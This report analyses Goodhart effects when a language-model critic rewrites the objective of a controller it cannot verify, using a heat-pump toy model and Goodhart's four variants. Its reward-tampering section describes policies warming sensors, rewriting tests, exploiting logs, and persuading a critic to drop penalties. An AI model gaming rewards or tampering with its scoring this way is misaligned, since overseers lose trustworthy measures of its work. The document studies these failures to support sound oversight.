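# Goodhart effects when a critic model edits an objective it cannot verify

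## The parts of the loop: goal, score, policy and critic

A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising a measurable score weakens or reverses the link between that score and the goal behind it. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed the pattern in monetary policy in the 1970s. In machine learning, the score usually stays fixed while a system learns to do well on it. Some recent set-ups add a second model, the critic, which is allowed to rewrite the score whenever it judges the change an improvement. If the critic cannot measure the goal, the score and the critic's verdicts can both improve while the system serves its purpose worse than before, which makes the failure hard to notice.

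Suppose an engineer wants a house to be comfortable at a reasonable price. A computer can't optimise that goal directly, so she writes a cost function that adds the cost of electricity to a penalty for every degree the rooms fall below the thermostat setting. A training program adjusts the heater's controller until the total is low. A language model then receives the logs (temperatures, power use, cost per day) and the code of the cost function, and returns a new version of the code. It might cut the penalty for cold rooms at night, with a comment explaining that people have blankets when they sleep. The program retrains the controller on the new function, the bill falls, and the language model rates the change a success, although nobody has asked the people in the house whether they are comfortable.

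*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, presents the two-part form of this example's cost function as representative. The ratio of the two weights sets the trade-off between energy and comfort, and it is hard to choose. According to *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for building controllers, performance is highly sensitive to the weights, engineers often tune them by hand, and a single set can hardly express the same trade-off across thousands of buildings. Having a language model choose the weights would save engineers work.

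*OccuReward* (Zaregarizi and Yavari, 2026) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write the scoring function for a controller in a simulated district of five residential buildings. The controller trained on the function and Gemini then revised the function, for three rounds. In the first two rounds, Gemini received only energy goals and results. In the third, it also received comfort scores for four groups of occupants. The comfort score of the worst-off group, women aged 65 to 95, was 0.12 out of 1 after each of the first two rounds and 0.80 after the third.

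This is a short workshop paper, and its comparison has limits. Zaregarizi and Yavari held the weight on fairness between occupants at zero in round two, so Gemini could not have used that term to help the older women even if it had guessed at the problem. The comfort scores are also calculated. Zaregarizi and Yavari used 13,440 comfort votes from an existing database to work out the air temperatures each group seemed to like, then scored the simulated rooms against those ranges. Their fairness index, which Gemini also received, reaches its ideal value of zero when all four groups are equally comfortable, but also when all four are equally miserable.

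### Terms

The *goal* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. A system's value on the goal is its *true quality*, or its *true cost* if lower is better. A *proxy* is a measurable score that stands in for the goal, and the *objective* is the proxy the system is currently training on. In round one of *OccuReward*, the comfort scores were a proxy but not part of the objective. Training maximises the objective if it is a *reward* and minimises it if it is a *cost*.

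The *policy* is the rule or network that chooses actions or outputs. A *controller* is a small policy that steers a physical or simulated system, sometimes with a single adjustable number. The *critic* is the model that proposes or approves changes to the objective. Actor-critic learning, an older family of algorithms, uses "critic" for a component that predicts future reward, which is more clearly called a *value estimator*. A *judge* is a model that scores outputs or behaviour, and the same language model often serves as both critic and judge. An *edit* is any change to the objective: a new weight, an extra reward term, a reworded scoring guide (a rubric), or a different judge.

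A proxy can differ from the goal and still be harmless. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a proxy misspecified when it fails to rank outcomes as the true objective would. Doubling every value of a cost function does not change how it ranks heaters, so an edit like this leaves the best policy unchanged. An edit that changes the ranking can do good or harm. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on the objective through behaviour that does not serve the goal.

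### The inner loop: training on a fixed objective

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, supply a simple case. Every five simulated minutes their controller gets a slightly noisy reading of the building's state and chooses a number *a* between −1 and 1, where positive values heat and negative values cool. It then receives a reward:

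R = w_temp · exp(−|T_in − T_set|) − w_econ · (p · |a| / p_max)

The exponential equals 1 when the indoor temperature T_in matches the setting T_set, 0.37 when the room is one degree off and 0.14 at two degrees. The other term penalizes power use in proportion to the current electricity price p, expressed as a fraction of the maximum price. The two w's are the weights on these terms.

Changing the weights can change which action scores higher. Suppose electricity is at half its maximum price, half power holds the room at the set temperature, and switching off lets it fall by one degree. With both weights at 0.5, holding the temperature scores 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 and switching off scores 0.18. With weights of 0.1 on comfort and 0.9 on cost, holding scores −0.125 and switching off scores 0.04, so the same training program now pushes the controller towards a cold room.

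Each reward covers five minutes. The *return* is the sum of a day's 288 rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor once for every step of delay. Demirel and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in training, so a reward an hour away counts for 89 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward at the end of the day for about 6 per cent. The discount factor is also part of the objective, and editing it would change how far ahead the controller plans.

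*Policy optimisation* is the search for the policy with the highest expected return. In many algorithms, the program repeatedly runs the current policy, identifies which actions led to better returns than expected, and makes those actions a little more probable in similar situations. Demirel and colleagues trained for a million steps, or about 3,500 simulated days. The reward alone guides the search, so anything it leaves out affects the result only by accident.

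In the *inner loop*, the policy changes while the objective stays fixed. Demirel and colleagues also placed a language model above their controllers, but it wasn't a critic because it only chose among the controllers or blended their actions, and left the reward unchanged. The reported gain, up to 5.1 per cent in mean reward over the best single controller, is therefore clear, since both figures were measured on the same scale. Once somebody edits the reward function, a rise from 200 to 210 may reflect a better controller or only a function that gives higher scores for the same behaviour.

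### The outer loop: changing the objective

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, put both loops in one line:

best r = argmax over r of F(L(r))

L is the whole inner loop, which takes a reward function r and returns a trained policy. F is a fitness function that grades the policy. The *outer loop* searches for the reward function whose trained policy gets the best grade. If F measured the goal, this would be an ordinary search, computationally demanding but sound in principle. Eureka, a well-known system in which a language model writes reward functions, needs a person to supply F. Cardenoso and Caarls removed this requirement with a system that derives its own success metrics from a written description of the machine and the task, then uses them to rank the candidate reward functions. F is then a second proxy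 based on the same description as the reward function, so a misreading that enters both will not show up in the grade.

With a critic in charge, the outer loop has five steps:

1. Train the policy on the current objective.
2. Observe the result: logs, sample outputs, scores, training curves.
3. Judge how well the policy is doing and where it falls short.
4. Edit the objective.
5. Accept the edit, or reject it and restore the old objective.

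Mistakes can enter at any step, but the last step, acceptance, determines whether they stay. Acceptance may depend on a measurement outside the critic's control, a person's approval, or the critic's own opinion. If it depends on the critic's opinion, step five repeats step three. Zaregarizi and Yavari describe no point at which a revised function could have been rejected. The strongest basis for acceptance is an *audit*, a measurement of true quality or a close stand-in that the designers keep out of training and hide from the critic. An audit also guards against *evaluator drift*, a change over time in what a judge rewards, which makes scores from different rounds incomparable.

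Loops of this kind are still a small part of the literature. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. Nearly all of the papers study improvement against a fixed, external evaluator, and systems that rewrite their own criteria without human review are rare. One annotator did the sorting, largely by automatic rules, so the proportions are rough.

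### Three meanings of "cannot verify"

To *verify* an edit is to establish that it serves the goal, using a check independent of the critic's opinion. Chen and colleagues use "verifier" only for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness, such as a proof checker, and call learned or prompted evaluators without that guarantee "judges". A critic may lack an independent check for different reasons.

Sometimes nobody measures the goal. The heater's logs contain no reports of comfort, and more runs would not add any. The critic can still work out how an edit changed everything in the logs, such as how much colder the bedroom got and how much power the heater saved. It can test whether the new code computes what its comment describes, and reject an edit that leads to a bedroom at 10 degrees. It also has general knowledge, for instance that infants tolerate cold badly, which is some evidence about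 comfort, though none of it comes from this house. But the critic is still guessing if it concludes that the sleeper is just as comfortable in a colder bedroom, and a plausible explanation does little to support that guess. For example, Zaregarizi and Yavari write that heavier weights on solar power and storage compensated for the warmer rooms the older women needed. Their table lists those women's preferred range as 21.3 to 23.8°C, which is below the 25 to 26°C at which the simulated buildings typically ran.

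Sometimes the critic has a measurement but too little data, so its estimate can have a wide margin of error. *OccuReward* reports a 3.2 per cent saving between rounds two and three, as its cost figure fell from 1.218 to 1.179. Each round was run with five random seeds, and the standard deviations were 0.037 and 0.057. If the runs are independent, the difference is about 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in four or five. Repeating trials reduces noise slowly, since halving the error takes four times as many trials. Repetition doesn't help when the trials are too short. Questionnaires from one week in October, however many there are, provide no data on January or on what ten years of hard use does to the compressor.

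Sometimes no finite check can settle whether a requirement is met. If the requirement is that the pipes never freeze, in any weather, for as long as the heater runs, a single frozen pipe refutes it, but no finite period without one confirms it. If the requirement is that the room always returns to the set temperature *eventually*, a finite log can neither confirm nor refute it, because a room that is cold on Tuesday may still recover. Reading the code doesn't solve the problem in general, because Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory, rules out any procedure that decides, for arbitrary programs, whether they have a given non-trivial property of behaviour.

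A heater controller is rarely an arbitrary program, though. For a simple controller in a simple model of the house, an engineer may be able to prove a lower bound on the pipe temperature, and the critic can have the proof checked. If there is no proof, the critic can test a finite version of the requirement, such as no freezing in forty recorded winters, and search for counterexamples, any of which would prove that the controller fails the requirement.

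### Goodhart's remark and its popular version

Central banks had trouble with proxies long before machine learning researchers did. In the early 1970s, many of them tried to control inflation by using the quantity of money as an intermediate target. According to Goodhart's first-person account, reposted on a central-banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), each country tended to choose the measure of money with the most stable past relation to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures countries had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity" would "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference volumes, identifies his paper *Problems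 of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience* as the first reference to the law.

By Goodhart's own account, his line was a joke based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. The oil shock of 1973–74 was also affecting the figures he had observed.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who restated the idea in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. Her sentence claims more than Goodhart's. He said that a relation between two quantities tends to fail once it is used for control, which could happen even if the banks counted the money perfectly. Strathern's version says the measure itself goes bad, and it drops the "tend to", so every target seems bound to fail.

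The older wording fits the heater better. The electricity meter stays accurate whatever the controller does, but the link between a low total cost and a comfortable household weakens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, likewise define a Goodhart effect by the relation between goal and proxy. They attribute the breakdown of that relation to four causes: noise, extreme conditions, interventions that bypass the goal, and agents with aims of their own.

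Goodhart wrote that authorities often have an incentive to show that they have met a target, and may hold back from intervening when they see those they regulate manipulating the result. A critic can also let manipulation go uncorrected, even without that incentive. If the only measure of success it has is a score it wrote, it may be unable to tell a bad edit from a good one.

### Mistaken edits and reward tampering

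The critic made an honest but mistaken edit when it cut the night-time penalty. It had permission to change the cost function and gave its reason, but it overestimated the effect of the blankets. The policy only learned the objective it received.

In *reward tampering*, the policy interferes with the machinery that produces or carries its reward. A controller that could blow warm air at the thermostat's sensor, or edit the file that stores the temperatures, could score as if the house were warm while the rooms stayed cold. Wang and colleagues list rewritten software tests and exploited logs as examples from language-model agents. They separate these from padding and flattery, which raise a score without interfering with the scoring machinery. Manheim and Garrabrant give a human example, a teacher who changes grades so that marks rise although the students have learned nothing.

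The two problems need different remedies. Write-protecting the log file makes it harder for a policy to tamper with it, but does not correct a critic's mistake about blankets. Asking the household would reveal the cold rooms in both cases, but would not by itself identify the cause.

The distinction is less clear when the critic reads the policy's output as text. A heater's log holds only numbers, but a language model in training may comment on its own work, and a critic that reads a complaint about an unfair length penalty may well remove the penalty. Training within a single round does not reinforce such complaints, because the benefit arrives only after the edit. But selecting among policies by their scores in later rounds could favour those whose complaints succeed. The policy would then have influenced its own reward, even though the critic made the edit honestly.

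## A one-parameter controller and a critic that edits its cost function

An honest edit to a cost function can do harm even while every visible score improves. The toy example below, invented for this report, shows this with a controller that has a single adjustable number. Its figures come from algebra, not from an experiment, so the reader can calculate the true cost exactly, although the critic in the example can't.

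Let x(t) be a room's error at step t, meaning how far its temperature is above or below the setting. A heat pump applies a correction u(t), while weather, doors and people add a disturbance w(t):

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The disturbances are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The controller follows the rule u(t) = −k·x(t), where k is the *gain*. At each step it applies a correction equal to a quarter of the error when the gain is 0.25, and to the whole error when the gain is 1.

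### Error, effort and the tuned gain

Putting the rule into the first equation gives x(t+1) = (1 − k)·x(t) + w(t). The new disturbance is independent of the error already in the room, so their variances add. Once the system has settled down, the error variance V is the same from one step to the next:

V = (1 − k)²V + 1, and therefore V = 1/(k(2 − k))

This holds for gains between 0 and 2, and outside that range the error never settles. The effort E is the average squared correction. Each correction is k times the error, so E = k²V = k/(2 − k). Between 0 and 1, a higher gain means less error and more effort.

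The objective is the cost V + λE, in which the weight λ is the price of effort. To find the gain that minimises it, write the cost as (1 + λk²)/(2k − k²) and set its derivative to zero:

2λk(2k − k²) = (1 + λk²)(2 − 2k)

After multiplying out, the cubic terms cancel and what remains is

λk² + k − 1 = 0

This equation also gives the lowest achievable cost, 1/k. Because λk² equals 1 − k, the numerator becomes 2 − k, which cancels the same factor in the denominator. A controller tuned to a gain of 0.5 therefore has a cost of exactly 2 under its own objective.

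The toy is the smallest case of the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem that the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as balancing deviations against control effort. Lall's Stanford lecture notes, *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control*, derive the general solution, which gives the same gain and the same cost of 1/k with the toy's constants. They also show that the best rule is proportional to the error, so a more complicated controller that received the same error would do no better under this objective.

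Shu, Chen and Li (2026) used an objective of this form in *Numbers Beat Words*, where they tested language models as tuners on a system of four coupled tanks and scored them by total error plus λ times the total movement of the control signal. The penalty on effort can also be expressed in words. In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) had language models choose the control actions directly, with and without a request in the prompt to use the actuator less. Deleting that request would be much like lowering λ.

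### The critic lowers λ

Suppose the true cost is V + 3E. The 3 stands for wear on the heat pump, in the same units as the discomfort from a fluctuating temperature. *Quantifying Maximum Actuator Degradation for a Given H2/H∞ Performance* (2024) lists wear among the causes of actuator degradation, which lowers performance and in severe cases leads to system failure.

The critic's logs contain the errors and the corrections but nothing about wear. It judges each controller by V alone. The engineer, being cautious, started with λ = 12. The critic concludes that the penalty on effort is keeping the heat pump from doing its job, lowers λ, has the controller retuned and finds that the temperature is steadier. It then does the same again, five times in all. The rounded results are:

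| λ | Gain k | Objective V + λE | V | E | True cost V + 3E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 2.29 | 0.14 | 2.71 |
| 6 | 0.333 | 3.00 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.667 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 2.63 |
| 0.3125 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 0.67 | 3.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Both the objective and V fall in every round. The true cost falls for two rounds and then rises, ending 47 per cent above its starting value. The best possible controller has λ = 3, a gain of 0.434 and a true cost of 2.30. The critic passed λ = 3 when moving from λ = 6 to λ = 2.

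*FPGA-based LQG controller and hardware-in-the-loop simulator implementation for nanomechanical systems* (2026) describes the mechanism in a real device, where large effort weights make the feedback conservative and small ones permit more aggressive control. The last row of the table is an old design called minimum-variance control. According to *Optimal exploration strategies for finite horizon regret minimization* (2022), it ideally leaves an output equal to the noise. In the toy, V can't fall below 1, because each disturbance arrives after the controller has chosen its correction.

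The critic was right each time it predicted that a smaller penalty would steady the temperature. A reviewer who checked its predictions against the logs would find a perfect record and might well give it more freedom.

The logs do show diminishing returns, which could have made the critic more cautious. Between the first two rows, V falls by 0.486 while E rises by 0.057, so each extra unit of effort removes 8.5 units of error variance. In the following rounds, that figure drops to 3.5, 1.25, 0.5 and then 0.125. An edit lowers the true cost only if the figure is above 3. The critic can calculate all five figures, but it doesn't have the threshold. General knowledge about machines might still help, since even a rough idea of what pumps cost could give it reason to question a final edit that increases effort by half to reduce the variance by 4 per cent.

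Real tuning loops also give the critic quantities that have no target. In *AgenticControl* (Narimani and Emami, 2025), one language model proposed the gain of a motor controller and another criticised the results. The critic received targets for mean squared error, settling time and overshoot, along with the control effort, which had no target. Leaving effort without a target did no harm. Lowering the gain from 60 to 20 cut the effort from 10,439 to 5,383 and also reduced the error, settling time and overshoot. The search ended after 27 trials at a gain of 12.75, still short of all three targets. Pursuing the targets happened to reduce effort in that system, whereas in the toy it increases effort. The critic could also only advise on the gain and could not change the targets.

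### How much of the gain comes from the edit

In the first round the objective drops from 4 to 3, which a progress chart would show as a 25 per cent improvement. Most of this drop happens before the controller changes. If λ goes from 12 to 6 while the gain stays at 0.25, the heat pump makes the same corrections and the room has the same temperatures, but the objective falls from 4 to 3.14. This drop of 0.86 is the *edit effect*. Retuning the gain to 0.333 then lowers the objective to 3, and this drop of 0.14 is the *policy effect*, the only part that involves a change in behaviour.

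Over all five rounds the objective falls by 3.00, of which the edits account for 2.50 and the retuning for 0.50. The edits account for an even larger share when they are smaller. If the critic lowers λ only from 12 to 11, the objective falls by 0.146, of which 0.143 is edit effect. This is because a tuned controller is at the minimum of its cost curve, where a small change of gain barely affects the cost (an instance of the envelope theorem). A cautious critic that makes many small edits will therefore produce a long record of progress that comes almost entirely from the changes to the objective.

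Scores under different objectives can't be compared directly. The score of 4 in the first row uses a weight of 12 on effort, while the score of 3 in the second uses a weight of 6. Lowering the weight on any penalty that is above zero lowers the score of every existing controller, good or bad, so the drop is no evidence about whether the edit was wise. Halving the entire cost function would lower the score from 4 to 2 without changing which controller is best.

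The policy effect is a real change, but not necessarily an improvement. When λ goes from 0.75 to 0.3125, retuning lowers the objective by 0.03 but raises the true cost by 0.42.

### Rescoring under a frozen objective

The edit effect disappears if the designers save every controller and score them all with one objective that never changes. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, recommend this for systems that modify themselves, and propose two comparisons. Scoring one saved version with several evaluators exposes drift in the evaluator, and scoring successive versions with one fixed evaluator measures change in the system. In the toy, the first comparison yields the 4 and the 3.14 for an unchanged controller. The second yields these columns:

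| Gain k | Objective at the time | Frozen at λ = 12 | Frozen at λ = 1 | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.43 | 2.71 |
| 0.333 | 3.00 | 4.20 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 5.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 0.667 | 1.50 | 7.13 | 1.63 | 2.63 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 9.04 | 1.71 | 3.04 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 13.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Differences within a frozen column come only from the controllers. But the best-scoring controller differs between the two frozen columns, and in neither column is it the one with the lowest true cost. With the original weight of 12, every edit looks harmful, including the two that lowered the true cost. With a weight of 1, the third edit looks like an improvement, although it raised the true cost by 0.29. Freezing the objective makes the scores comparable, but it doesn't add the missing penalty for wear.

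The critic in the toy example already judges by a fixed criterion, V, which is the objective with λ set to zero. V means the same thing in every round, but it leaves out wear.

Freezing the first objective has another drawback if the designers use it to accept or reject edits. The first controller was optimal for λ = 12, so no later controller can score better under that objective, and a rule that required an improvement would reject every edit that changed behaviour. This would have prevented the damage in the last three rounds, but also the benefit of the first two. The frozen score is more useful as an alarm, because a rise from 4 to 13 is a good reason for someone to look at the heat pump.

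Edits to a controller's cost function can pass such a test when they are judged by a separate, fixed score. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026) describes a learner that changes the cost weights of a driving controller within set limits. Each step is scored by a separate loss with fixed weights on speed error, lateral error, jerk and steering rate. New cost weights can improve that score only by changing how the vehicle drives. The designers still had to decide how heavily to penalize jerk relative to speed error, and the learner cannot correct a bad choice.

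### What one measurement of wear would add

Suppose a technician inspects the heat pump while it runs at a gain of 0.333 and estimates the cost of wear at 0.6 per step, in the units of the objective. The logged effort is 0.2. If wear is proportional to effort, the cost of wear per unit of effort is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so the critic can set λ = 3 and stop editing. With this estimate, the critic could also have calculated in advance that its third edit would raise the true cost from 2.33 to 2.63.

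The measurement needn't be very accurate. If the technician is wrong by 20 per cent in either direction, the critic chooses λ = 2.4 or λ = 3.6, and the true cost is 2.31 instead of 2.30. It matters more that the measurement is in usable units and that wear is proportional to effort. A report that a bearing has lost a few microns of metal is no use until somebody decides how much discomfort is worth accepting to avoid that wear. Finding out whether wear rises steadily with effort or sharply beyond some threshold would take further readings at other gains.

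People who know what wear costs can also supply the weight on effort by comparing outcomes. If someone prefers the controller with a gain of 0.5 to the one at 0.667, they weight a unit of effort at more than 1.25 units of variance. If they also prefer 0.5 to 0.333, the weight must be below 3.5. Those two answers rule out the critic's last three edits. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (2025) uses such comparisons to fit the objective of a more complex controller, and reports good results from 50 recorded runs and a few hundred evaluations of a preference function. The method depends on what the people comparing outcomes know, because occupants who notice only the temperature would always choose the steadier room, as the critic does.

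### What the toy leaves out

The controller in the toy example can't model its critic. Its gain of 0.5 is the solution to one equation, and the possibility that λ will fall next week doesn't affect it. The controller also can't persuade the critic to drop a penalty, as a language model might.

The controllers in the table also differ only in how strongly they act, so the true cost rises gradually and never exceeds 4. A policy with millions of parameters may have ways of lowering the measured error that nobody considered, such as warming the sensor instead of the room, and an edit that removes one penalty could make such a strategy the best available.

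Tuning always succeeds in the toy example because the equation has one usable solution. In the four-tank system of Shu and colleagues, a standard local optimiser failed in all ten runs from balanced starting points. A critic that sees a poor result in such a system has to work out whether the objective was wrong or the optimiser got stuck, and it may edit a good objective because training failed.

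The logs are also accurate and unlimited. In a real house, assuming Gaussian disturbances and five-minute steps, confirming the last 4 per cent drop in variance at two standard errors would take about 10,000 steps, or five weeks, with each controller. The critic's job would be harder still if the logs were misleading or if wear showed up only years later.

Removing the effort penalty can also cause a failure that the toy doesn't have. *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives two reasons for adding such a penalty: it accounts for effort, and it makes the method usable on some systems that pure minimum-variance control can't handle. On those systems, a controller tuned with λ at zero can keep the measured error low while its corrections grow without limit. A critic that judged by V alone would miss this, although the logged effort figures would show it.

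Finally, the critic doesn't learn. It applies one rule five times, and only λ changes. If it could learn from repair bills, it might discover what wear costs, but if it learned from its own past verdicts, it would be learning from five apparent successes and would probably lower the next penalty with more confidence.

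## Four ways a proxy fails, and the form each takes when a critic edits it

The critic in the toy example had accurate logs, a correct model of the room and a controller that couldn't react to the critic. It went wrong only because its logs contained no measure of wear. When a critic lacks those advantages, its edit can fail for other reasons, which call for different repairs. Manheim and Garrabrant sort these reasons into four variants that Garrabrant introduced in 2017: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

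In the basic model in "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law", a regulator who cannot observe the goal accepts every state of the world in which the proxy exceeds a threshold. A critic that accepts every edit above a certain score is in the same position. This selection is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects. Causal effects also require the regulator to change something in the system, and adversarial effects require another agent.

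### Regressional: keeping the luckiest edit

When a score equals the goal plus noise, the highest-scoring options tend to be both good and lucky. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the chosen team will play worse than its height suggests.

Suppose a critic drafts ten edits, tries each in one short training run and keeps the edit with the best score. Let g be the true improvement from an edit and e the error of its trial, both normally distributed with mean 0 and independent of each other. The score is s = g + e. Its covariance with g is Var(g), and its variance is Var(g) + Var(e). For normal variables, the expected value of g given s is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of s:

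E[g | s] = s · Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(e))

If both variances are 1, the slope is one half. The score has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the best of ten independent normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winning edit therefore has an expected score of 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18 and an expected true value of 1.09. With noiseless trials, the critic would have picked an edit with an expected true value of 1.54.

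In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove the same formula for reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two outputs people prefer. They note that if such noise is the only fault, a higher score always means a higher expected true value. The critic's chosen edit is worth half its logged value, but it is still the best choice on the evidence. This depends on the noise being well behaved. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that harder selection can become useless or harmful when the errors have heavier tails than the goal.

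Recording the inflated score causes further problems. Even if all ten edits did nothing, the best would score 1.54 on average, so a critic that reported its best score each round would report steady progress. An inflated score can also block better edits. Suppose the winner's 2.18 stays in the log as the score to beat, although the edit is really worth 1.09. A later edit worth 1.5 would fall short of 2.18 about three times in four.

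Demski and Garrabrant's remedy is a Bayes estimate, which pulls each score towards the typical value, and pulls noisier scores more strongly. If every edit has been run once, this halves all the scores and doesn't change their ranking. The ranking can change if some edits have been run more often than others. An edit that scored 2.0 in a single run has an estimated value of 1.0, while one that averaged 1.5 over four runs has an estimated value of 1.2. Running all ten edits four times would also help, because the winner's expected score would fall to 1.72 while its expected true value rose to 1.38. The estimate's accuracy depends on its assumptions about the noise and about how much edits usually achieve, and a critic that has never measured the goal has little basis for either.

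### Extremal: an edit that leaves the familiar range

In an extremal effect, selection pushes the system into a region where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model whose training data contain only cases where the longer answer is better. The model learns to reward length, and a policy trained against it keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen policies produce very long answers where a short one would have been better.

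The heat pump shows how this can happen to an edit. Suppose the critic tries its edits in a simulator that uses the base controller's equation, but in the real house each correction responds to the temperature reading from one step earlier:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1) + w(t)

Let C be the covariance between one error and the next. Multiplying the equation by x(t) and averaging gives C = V − kC, so C = V/(1 + k). Squaring both sides of the equation and averaging gives V = V + k²V − 2kC + 1. Substituting for C leaves

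V = (1 + k) / ((1 − k)·k·(2 + k))

| Gain k | V in the simulator | V in the house |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.29 | 2.96 |
| 0.333 | 1.80 | 2.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.40 |
| 0.667 | 1.13 | 2.81 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 4.02 |
| 1 | 1.00 | grows without limit |

The simulator ranks the controllers correctly up to a gain of 0.5. An engineer who checked those three rows in the house would find the temperature steadier after each edit, as the simulator had predicted. The next edit makes the temperature less steady, and at the gain the simulator ranks highest, the heat pump swings the temperature further and further in both directions. At a gain of 0.8, the true cost in this house, including wear at 3 per unit of effort, is 11.7, up from 3.5 at the first gain.

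Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal effects into two kinds. In *model insufficiency*, the proxy rests on a simplified relation that is roughly right within the observed range and increasingly wrong outside it. The missing delay is an example, because it exists at every gain but matters more as the gain rises. In a *change in regime*, the underlying process differs beyond some boundary. A heat pump with a safety switch that shuts it down above a certain load would have such a boundary, and data from lower loads would not show it.

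One remedy is to optimise less. Demski and Garrabrant discuss *quantilization*, in which the designer specifies a trusted distribution of options with an average error of at most c, and the program picks at random from the best-scoring fraction f of them. The expected overestimate is at most c/f, because in the worst case the chosen fraction contains all the error. If engineers trusted gains between 0.2 and 0.6 equally and set f to one tenth, the program would pick a gain between 0.56 and 0.6, and V in the house would be between 2.47 and 2.56. The lowest possible V is 2.39, at a gain of 0.466.

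This approach depends mostly on the trusted range. Demski and Garrabrant ask where such distributions would come from, and they warn that turning up the acceptable risk seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. If a critic were allowed to edit the range, simulated scores would improve each time it raised the upper limit. Asking the critic how risky an extreme edit is may not help much. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that any set of prior beliefs can anticipate the problems of proposals optimised to look good according to those same beliefs.

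### Causal: reading the logs backwards

In a causal Goodhart effect, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal as one would expect from the correlation. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

So far the disturbances in the toy model have had a variance of 1 every day, but in a real house some days are rougher than others. At a fixed gain, the error variance V and the effort E are both proportional to the variance of the disturbances. With a gain of 0.5, V is always four times E. A day with half the usual variance has a V of 0.67 and an E of 0.17, and a day with twice the usual variance has a V of 2.67 and an E of 0.67.

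A critic that fits a line through the data from these days will get a nearly perfect fit, and may conclude that cutting effort by one unit also cuts error variance by four. Raising the penalty on effort then appears to reduce both. The critic raises λ from 2 to 12, and retuning lowers the gain from 0.5 to 0.25. On an ordinary day, effort falls from 0.33 to 0.14, as intended. The line predicts an error variance of 0.57 at that effort, but the error variance rises from 1.33 to 2.29. The weather had made effort and error variance rise and fall together, even though the corrections were reducing the error.

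Comparing only days with similar weather wouldn't help the critic. At a fixed gain, those days differ in effort only by chance, so the logs don't show what less effort does in the same weather. Someone could still use the correlation to identify last year's steadiest days by picking those with the least effort, because choosing among past days doesn't change them.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish causal Goodhart effects by whether the regulator intervenes on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, on an intermediate step between them, or on the proxy itself. They call the last case *metric manipulation*. The edit to λ comes closest to this case, although λ also has an unwelcome effect of its own. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton (2020) constructed a toy problem in which a learning agent can alter a variable that otherwise predicts its reward, and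 classed it as metric manipulation.

A causal effect can occur even when the theory is correct. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses an accurate model of wind speeds to choose sites for windmills, then builds so many in one area that they change the wind. A critic's edits can similarly change the critic's own data. Once the gain is 0.25, the error variance is sixteen times the effort instead of four times, so the relation the critic learned from the old logs no longer describes the new ones.

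The remedy is to find out what would happen under a different action (the counterfactual), which an experiment can do here. If a coin toss each morning set the controller's λ to 2 or 12, the weather would be the same on average in both groups of days, and the days with λ = 12 would have about 71 per cent more error variance.

### Adversarial: an agent that responds to the critic

In adversarial effects, another agent with its own aims exploits the regulator's reliance on the proxy. Unlike a controller with one number, a language-model policy can do this if it has information about how the critic judges. So can a language model that drafts edits for another model to approve.

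Manheim and Garrabrant separate these cases by the source of the agent's motive. In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent already has a different goal and knows what the regulator will select for. In a *cobra effect*, the regulator creates the motive with an incentive. The name comes from colonial India, where the British supposedly offered a bounty on dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A policy in training resembles the cobra breeders because the objective supplies the incentive.

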